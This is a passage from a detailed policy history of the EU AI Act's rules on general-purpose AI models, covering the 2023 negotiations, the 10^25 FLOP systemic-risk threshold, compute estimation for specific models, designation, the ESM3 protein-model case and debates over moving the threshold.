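The stricter duties would have fallen mainly on OpenAI, Google and other foreign companies. Mistral's only released model was far below the top tier. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of its size, 7 billion weights, would need about 240 trillion tokens of data to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Meta had used 2 trillion for Llama 2. In their non-paper, the governments accepted that every developer should have to provide a model card, but they rejected the duties that only the largest developers would have had. They did so even though a law that burdened American companies and spared Mistral might have appealed to France and Germany on grounds of national advantage.

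The figures give little support to the obvious explanation, that the three governments objected because of the cost of compliance. A December post on Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated compliance at about 1% of the cost of developing a model below the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it. O said in 2026 that the threshold was no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, and that he was worried about smaller companies.

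The companies' plans explain more, because neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha intended to stay small. Mensch said he meant to compete with Google and Meta, and Aleph Alpha had just announced funding commitments of $500 million. Companies with such plans would expect to reach the top tier within a few years. In early November nobody could tell them where that tier would begin, because the Council wanted to let the Commission set the criteria later.

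Mensch also doubts that regulation of any kind helps European companies. In May 2026 he told the same French inquiry, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), that new rules favour whoever has the most lobbyists to shape how authorities apply them, and that the Americans have far more of them in Brussels. He was not speaking of the 2023 tier, but his argument implies that Google could influence how a rule aimed at it was applied more easily than Mistral could. Mistral's own experience does not fit this argument well, since it got a hearing at the Élysée in 2023 with a staff of 22.

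## The December 2023 deal and France's last objections

### The Commission's compromise

The Commission circulated its compromise on 19 November, one day after the non-paper. The compromise replaced Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and "general-purpose AI system". According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), it defined a general-purpose AI model as one that could do many different tasks well, however its developer released it, so open-weight models counted too. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one based on an AI model and able to serve a variety of purposes.

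The new wording was easier for governments to accept because the Council had written about general-purpose systems since 2021, and the three governments did not object to rules for them. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) later described the final law as a mix of the two institutions' positions that used the Council's terminology. But the duties still fell on the model, as Parliament wanted and the three governments did not.

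The Commission also took two ideas from the non-paper. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to keep technical documentation up to date, as set out in model cards, and codes of practice would cover at least the transparency duties. The Commission kept the two tiers. Digital Watch, a digital policy newsletter, said the compromise watered down the transparency duties and noted that the code for models with systemic risk would not be binding. Taylor Wessing also thought the compromise weakened the rules overall.

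MEPs replied in a working document on 24 November. DLA Piper reports that they could accept codes of practice, but only on top of binding transparency rules for all models, and only if small companies, civil society and academics drafted them. Both sides now accepted codes, but disagreed about whether the codes would replace legal duties or help companies meet them.

It is unclear what compute threshold the Commission proposed, if any. The Commission did not publish its proposal, and neither DLA Piper nor Digital Watch mentions a figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written before the final text was public, reports that negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP but does not attribute any of them to the Commission. The Spanish presidency used 10^26 in the text it sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. The presidency may have copied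 the figure from the Commission, since its next draft marks changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", but that is a guess.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The presidency told the ambassadors that its text contained "only very limited obligations", which was true compared with its own October paper. The Council of the EU note of 28 November dropped both the outside testers and the independent auditors. Providers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and help the Commission draw up the codes. They could show compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved.

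A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered no model then on sale. Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor, knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two others above even 10^25 FLOP. But the text also presumed that a model belonged in the upper tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and OpenAI's models could well have met that criterion.

The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept adding measurements of energy use to the codes and exempting open-source models that posed no systemic risk. The ambassadors were due to discuss the text on 1 December. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach.

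The presidency circulated another draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, during the trilogue session of 6 and 7 December, and it leaked at once. The draft lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and made the number of business users one of several factors for the Commission to weigh when designating a model. Providers in the upper tier again had to carry out adversarial testing, though not with outside testers, and had to report energy use. Providers of other models no longer had a separate duty to evaluate them by standard methods, and most of the remaining duties did not apply to open-source models below the upper tier. *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, a Reuters report (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023), named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as notable European companies in the open-source field.

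The presidency also conceded on who could change the threshold. In November it had proposed changing it through implementing acts, which the member states vote on. The December draft instead provided for delegated acts, which the Commission adopts and either Parliament or the Council can veto.

A new recital, an explanatory paragraph before the law's articles, gave examples of systemic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The drafters took these examples from "international approaches". The November text had named only national security, public policy and public health. After governments had argued about start-ups for a month, the draft described catastrophic risk more explicitly than any of the Council's earlier papers.

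### Thirty-seven hours

The trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and broke off at 1pm on Thursday. In those 22 hours the negotiators provisionally settled the rules for models. They met again at 9am on Friday and, according to Agence Europe, reached a deal on the whole law shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks in all. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported during the talks that the outcome on models was close to the Commission's November proposal. Codes would complement the rules, as Parliament had demanded.

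The French, German and Italian governments had not changed their minds. Luca Bertuzzi (2024), who was covering the negotiations for Euractiv, writes that they received the agreement coldly. But Spain, which held the presidency, negotiated for the Council as a whole, so it could agree to a text that three members disliked and leave them to look for a fourth to help block it. In November Spain had seemed unlikely to take that risk. By December, the alternative was quite possibly no law before the European elections, because the Belgian presidency that took over in January would have had only a few weeks to finish the work. Parliament was united in thinking it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden on smaller companies.

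Tudorache had expected the negotiators to trade concessions across issues, and the result looks as if they did. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on models, and that the Council had the upper hand on Friday, when the talks turned to policing and national security. Parliament dropped its demand for a full ban on real-time remote biometric identification, so police would be able to use it, for example, to prevent terrorist attacks or to find victims and suspects of certain serious crimes. The reports do not mention an explicit exchange, and the negotiators had settled the rules for models a day earlier. Still, the police exceptions later helped win over part of the French government.

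### What the three governments got

| Issue | Non-paper, 18 November | Agreement, 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | Opposed | Two tiers, with a presumption at 10^25 FLOP |
| Codes | Instead of binding rules | One way to comply with binding rules |
| Sanctions | None at first; possible later, after repeated breaches | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Model cards | The one mandatory element | A possible format for documentation that the law demands |
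| Open source | No binding duty beyond a model card for any model, open or closed | Exempt from documentation duties, but not from copyright duties or the upper tier |

The governments lost outright on the tiers. They also lost on sanctions, although the final Act delays fines for providers of general-purpose models until a year after their duties begin. This grace period is roughly what the governments had asked for in their non-paper, but it has a fixed end, and the Commission can then impose a fine without first proving repeated breaches or carrying out an impact assessment.

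They did better on codes than the table suggests. Under the December text, a provider in the upper tier has to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the details are left to the code, which the AI Office could invite providers to help write. Companies therefore had a second chance to influence the rules after the law had passed. The drafters anticipated this problem and allowed the Commission to step in with implementing acts if the code was late or the AI Office found it inadequate.

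On model cards, the governments got little more than a drafters' footnote about adding a recital to say that providers could use them. The required documentation goes well beyond the examples in the non-paper. It has to cover the source of the training data, how the developer selected it, the compute used for training, and the energy consumed. The AI Office and national authorities can demand to see it.

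The open-source exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly, but the three governments probably hadn't pushed for it. The presidency had asked the ambassadors whether they could *accept* it, and the same question covered the energy measurements, which Parliament had demanded. Open-source groups and DIGITALEUROPE had been lobbying for an exemption for months.

Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless concluded that the French, German and Italian front had been "largely successful". It argued that the December deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left only transparency rules for most models. It said GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold.

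The three governments' revolt did not weaken the rules for developers below the threshold. The deal was much weaker than Parliament's Article 28b, as these developers no longer had to reduce risks, run a quality management system or register their models. But Parliament had given up uniform rules in October, before the three governments intervened. The presidency's draft of 5 November would have required developers outside the top tier only to document their models and comply with copyright law. The December text required slightly more, adding information for downstream companies and a public summary of the training data.

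It probably did weaken the upper one. The presidency's October paper and its draft of 5 November provided for audits of the most powerful models, but the audits disappeared after the meeting of 9 November. Adversarial testing returned in December, but a company can do it internally. This was a loss for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, because a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. However, the threshold fell tenfold in the final week, to a level that France considered too low.

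The companies were satisfied. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes both men, and their statements support its claim better than the list of deleted duties does. The governments defending these companies did not get what they had asked for in the non-paper, so "largely successful" is a fair description of Mistral's campaign but overstates the governments' success.

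### France holds out

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the law, called the deal "historic". But on 11 December, three days after it was reached, Macron told an innovation event in Toulouse "in all honesty" that it was not a good idea, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. He warned that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, while the British would face no such rules. If Europe lost leaders or pioneers because of the law, he said, it would have to look at the rules again. Brussels Signal took him to be rejecting the EU's plans as a whole. Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023) reports the narrower claim that Europe should not regulate AI more than countries like the United States do, which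 fits the rest of his remarks better.

Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, joined in on 27 December, complaining that the strict hurdles for large foundation models would distort competition and disadvantage newcomers and smaller companies. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which kept the strict duties for an upper tier that contained hardly any models and none from newcomers. The objection makes more sense for a company that planned to grow into that tier, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha did. According to Akin, the three governments were working on a common position, and it was unclear whether they wanted to block the law or only to extract concessions such as the periodic review Macron had called for.

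Governments had little room to change the deal after December, because negotiators had closed the operative articles and only the recitals and legal polishing remained. Bertuzzi reports that governments tried informally to influence the recitals. Belgium took over the presidency in January, presented the final text on 24 January, and told member states to accept or reject it as it stood. It kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit last-minute lobbying. France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for allies, either to win changes or to reject the deal.

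Germany settled the matter on 30 January, when Wissing dropped his objections. His party, the liberal FDP, had wanted lighter rules, but its coalition partners did not, which left him isolated in the government. Without Germany, France and Italy would have needed at least two more states to block the law. Italy did not want a quarrel, because it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and had no leading AI start-up to defend.

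The French government was divided. The economy ministry opposed the deal. The culture ministry supported it to protect authors and other rightsholders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police.

According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France's last two objections were that the duty to publish information about training data was too broad and that the threshold for systemic risk was too low. The second objection concerned future models, since no French model was near 10^25 FLOP but French companies hoped to get there. The 10^26 threshold in the November draft would have let them use ten times as much compute before reaching the upper tier. The day after the deal, Hacker had found the upper tier's duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but the threshold too high, because so few models were above it.

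On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. France voted for it "with strict conditions", which did not change the threshold. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France had obtained a regular update of the threshold. France also got a mention of business secrecy in a recital, which future delegated acts would have to take into account. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard", but a source told Agence Europe that the definition of models with systemic risk was unchanged and that Paris would have to pay "close attention" when the Commission drafted the delegated acts. France also offered to host part of the new AI Office and said it intended to be closely involved in its work.

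### Mistral and Microsoft

Later that month, after the governments had approved the text but before Parliament voted, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft under which it would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the partnership to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, though it was much smaller. The Green MEPs who suspected that Mistral had been a front addressed their request to Breton and to Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, and cited the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission said it would examine the partnership under competition law.

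The partnership damaged the political case that Mistral's supporters had made in 2023. The French and German governments had wanted lighter rules so that Europe could have its own AI companies to compete with the Americans. But the European champion they were defending was arranging to rely on an American company's computers. Ministers either did not know about the talks with Microsoft, which MLex later reported, or left them out of their public argument.

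The evidence that Mistral was a front is much weaker. Microsoft's €15 million was about a seventh of what Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding, and an investment of that size does not usually give an investor control over a company's political positions. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no instructions from Microsoft and no payments for lobbying. If the American companies did lobby less towards the end, shared interests would explain this just as well as a secret arrangement.

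### Adoption and the promised review

None of this delayed the law. Parliament's two lead committees had endorsed the text in February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. More members voted for it than for Parliament's own, stricter version in June 2023, which had received 499 votes in favour. Open Future records that the Council adopted the Act unanimously in May.

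In a written statement attached to the Council's vote and printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France welcomed the Act and repeated its support for a declaration the Commission had made at the ambassadors' meeting on 2 February. According to France's summary, the Commission had promised to consult experts and companies so that the Act would not duplicate other rules, and to provide a template for the summary of training data that would balance business confidentiality against copyright holders' rights. The law was also to be "amended and updated as necessary" as technology advanced, in particular the criteria for classifying general-purpose models.

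As France summarised it, this last promise included no figure or date and did not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. It also added little to the law, because the December text already allowed the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act. More than two years later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

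## The systemic-risk tier: definition, compute presumption and duties

The Act defines systemic risk by what a model can do and how much harm could follow. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which France thought too low, is not part of that definition. Companies and the Commission use compute as a proxy to identify which models to examine first.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The draft of 6 December 2023, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose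 AI systems*, required both reach and harm. The final text requires only one of them, so a model with few users can meet this part of the definition if it could do serious enough harm.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the definition depends on a comparison with other models rather than a fixed level of ability. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets this as covering any model "amongst the most advanced", although the literal wording would cover only the leader. The Commission also expects the standard to rise over time. A model could therefore drop out of the tier because competitors had overtaken it, even though its own capabilities had not changed. This makes the definition a poor fit for the gravest risks, because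 a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous after a more capable one is released.

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to place a model in the systemic-risk tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Under Recital 111, however, a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. In practice, the Commission starts from capabilities and leaves the provider to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

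### Where the list of dangers came from

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, beginning with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health and democratic processes. A more specific list follows: deliberate misuse and loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The wording is almost identical to the draft of 6 December, except that the drafters removed a reference to "otherwise harmful content".

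The "international approaches" that the recital mentions without naming were mainly the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023 under their Hiroshima process. The G7 code lists risks involving weapons, cyber attacks, infrastructure, self-replication, discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions, in the same order as the recital and in nearly the same words. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed two days later at an AI safety summit in Britain.

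France, Germany and Italy, as G7 members, had agreed to both documents. They circulated their non-paper against binding rules on 18 November, when the G7 code was 19 days old. This was consistent, because the code was voluntary and they wanted voluntary codes. But they could hardly object to a list they had just endorsed, which may explain why the most alarming passage in the law caused so little argument. Its wording came more from diplomacy than from Parliament's proposals.

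A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties by itself. Recital 110 does not rank its examples, so a provider could read it as treating biased output and nerve agents as equally important. It lists factors that make the risks worse, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, the way its developer releases it, and "the potential to remove guardrails". The last two matter most for models that anyone can download.

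### How a model enters the tier

Article 51, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces with its recitals in *Art. 51 AI Act*, sets out two routes into the systemic-risk tier. A model is in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

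Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing time well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The provider must give the estimate to two significant digits in the notification and explain how it arrived at it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the total, even after release.

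In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) thought that developers would usually be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final run. A notification at that stage would give little information about risk because the model has not been trained yet, so they recommended further reports after training. They wrote that the Commission could check the figures by comparing two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers, or asking cloud companies for their records, but found it unclear whether the Act gives it the authority to demand those records.

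A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It would usually do this by showing, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on its own safeguards, because the law already requires providers of models in the tier to reduce the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and stop if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

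For designation, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks, and the model's autonomy and access to tools
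- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and can fine the provider for the failure. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date.

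### What providers in the tier must do

Article 55 adds four duties to the documentation and copyright rules that apply to general-purpose models generally. As the European Commission summarises them, providers must:

- evaluate the model by standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
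- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

Their technical documentation must cover more, including evaluation results and the adversarial testing behind them. It also covers energy use, which was a separate duty in the December draft.

The duties last as long as the model is in use. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so renaming an update does not make it a new one. Nobody has to approve a model before its release, and Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a provider must withhold it. The duty to mitigate risks could mean almost anything from adding a warning label to cancelling a release, depending on the Code of Practice.

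### Why 10^25

Neither the Act nor its recitals explain the number. Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose it to catch models as capable as the best ones at the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same purpose and adds that training such a model was estimated to cost tens of millions of euros.

The figures fit this explanation. One way to estimate compute is from the hardware:

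C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice. GPT-4 reportedly needed about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which can do roughly 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If OpenAI ran them for three months at 35% of peak speed, both ordinary values for a large model, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

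In an October paper for the negotiators, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers "unsuitable". It wanted rules only for high-risk applications, and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. France, Germany and Italy proposed something very similar a month later.

The best-known defence of the measure is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that compute is the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. In support, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, found that among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next word. Outsiders can also check a developer's figure to some extent, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers.

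They acknowledge that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill with little extra compute. This is a weakness in a law concerned with weapons, where a single skill may be what matters. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) repeats the harsher criticism that thresholds such as 10^25 are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding. Nothing special happens to a model at 10^25, but a first filter can be somewhat arbitrary if later steps correct its mistakes. The strength of the criticism therefore depends on how well rebuttal and designation do this.

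### What counts as training compute

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model). In its Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data altogether, because an auditor cannot easily tell it from human writing or identify the model that produced it.

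Providers can also leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers. The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total, so a distilled model can have much of the large model's ability while its official compute is a small fraction of the large model's.

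### The estimate for five models

For language models, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb from the start of this history, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six comes from adding up the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

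Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process any given token. Erben and colleagues say the formula should then use only the active parameters, because the others are not used to process that token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
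| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 40 billion of 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, 2024) | 123 billion (all) | Undisclosed | Crosses 10^25 at 13.6 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) | 41 billion of 675 billion | Undisclosed | Crosses 10^25 at 41 trillion tokens |

The developers of all five published the weights. Llama 3.1 is well above the threshold, and a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, comes to 4.06 × 10^25. The two Chinese models are below it. DeepSeek-V3 is below it only if active parameters alone are counted, since counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek's reported chip time supports counting only active parameters. Pre-training took about 2.7 million hours, which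 gives 3.3 × 10^24 if the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed.

Mistral Large 2 came out in the same month as Llama 3.1. If Mistral used nearly as much data as Meta, its model crossed the threshold seven months after the December deal, which would confirm the French government's worry that French companies would soon reach the upper tier. Mistral Large 3 has over five times as many parameters as Large 2 but activates only a third as many for each token, so Mistral could train it on three times as much data before crossing the threshold.

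These estimates leave out fine-tuning and synthetic data, which are becoming a larger share of the total. For R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, DeepSeek spent around 20% of its compute budget on the stages after pre-training. An addition of that size would still leave V3 far from the 10^25 threshold, because V3 would need to triple its compute to reach it. The estimates also leave out the compute a model uses to answer, as does the Act, which counts only compute used before deployment. Reasoning models get better results by working longer on each answer, but that extra compute does not count toward the threshold.

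### General-purpose models and modified models

Only general-purpose models can be in the tier, and the Act defines them loosely, as models that show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's Guidelines therefore add another compute figure. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

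The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because academics and nonprofits had trained them for research. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be. The figure is only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it.

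Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, a modified model that meets this test is also in that tier, and its new provider has to notify the Commission.

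For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, four times what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this threshold. Someone who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests needs only a tiny fraction of that compute, so they will normally not become a provider under this test. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones. Recital 110 also lists the removal of guardrails among the factors that increase risk. Developers of open-weight models in the tier therefore have to account for guardrail removal in their own assessments.

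### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the weakness of the compute test obvious. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) expects more efficient training to keep reducing the compute needed, but accepts that companies need a clear line and that a test with many vague criteria would discourage innovation.

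Regnier answered that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities, and Pinsent Masons thought DeepSeek a very likely candidate. Even without designation, Article 51 in principle covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the Commission has to specify the benchmarks in a delegated act, and according to its Guidelines, until it does, only the compute threshold and the rule on modified models trigger the duty to notify. The developer of an efficient model can therefore release it without notifying the Commission.

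The delay matters most for open-weight models. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then people may have copied the weights thousands of times. According to Recital 112, one reason for early notification is that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release. Designation works better for a model that its developer offers only as an online service.

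### The ESM3 case

Designation does not help with a model that is not general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, lets anyone download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, and offers the larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

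Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, turning it into a weapon and learning from tests. They call these judgements subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Although the danger is disputed, the legal problem is fairly clear.

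ESM3 does not generate human language, so it does not meet the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. The Guidelines also give a model of "physical systems" as an example of a model outside the rules. Because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, the Commission cannot designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. That mention would still apply to a language model that can also read or write such sequences.

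The paper mistakenly gives the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the Commission's indicator. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the correct figure is only 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The smallest version, which anyone can download, therefore also fails the compute part of the test, by a factor of about 15.

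A delegated act can change the thresholds and Annex XIII, but not the definition of a general-purpose model. A recital proposed in the December draft would have supported letting the Commission update the technical elements of the definition, but the final Recital 98 omits that language. The Commission could still revise its Guidelines, which are not binding and already accept that a model can be general-purpose without meeting the indicator. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Recital 98 treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The EU's Court of Justice would decide whether designing many kinds of protein is a "wide range of distinct tasks".

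### Whether to move the threshold

By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP, according to Kumar and Manning. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some of these would fall outside the Act, for example because their developers do not offer them in the EU. Erben and colleagues projected a total of between 25 and 2,007 models up to August 2026, a range so wide that nobody could confidently predict how many the AI Office would have to supervise.

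They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought the existing threshold would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also gave the argument for lowering it, that developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Regnier had pointed to both trends in the same statement.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the tier's purpose. If the tier is meant to warn regulators about new abilities, they need to see only the leading models, and the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it is meant to control every model with a dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act supports both readings, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the time, while Recital 110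 lists weapons risks that fit the second purpose. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and leave DeepSeek-V3 at a thirtieth of the threshold instead of a third. A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also cover many weaker models.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves automatically. If the tier covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, it would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Erben and colleagues argued that companies could not plan for a moving threshold and that the leading laboratories could shift it by choosing what to disclose. Another study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since risks such as bias depend on that.

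The rebuttal process already accounts in part for advances in AI. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether its compute still suggests that it is among the most advanced. A model just over 10^25 should therefore have a stronger case as the most advanced models use more compute. But its provider must make that case while carrying out the duties, which is harder for a small company than for Google.

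The final Act put more pressure on the Commission to update the threshold than the December draft had. The draft said that the Commission "is empowered" to amend it, while Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act sets no deadline, however, and the Commission decides what is necessary. It planned to brief governments in September 2025 on updating the figure, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, but Bertuzzi found it still uncommitted in April 2026. The EU then amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, marks no changes to that article and still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines six days later.

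## The open-source exemption: what it covers and where it ends

The open-source exemption applies only to models below the systemic-risk tier. A developer that publishes such a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the two sets of documentation otherwise required. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

### From the whole law to three duties

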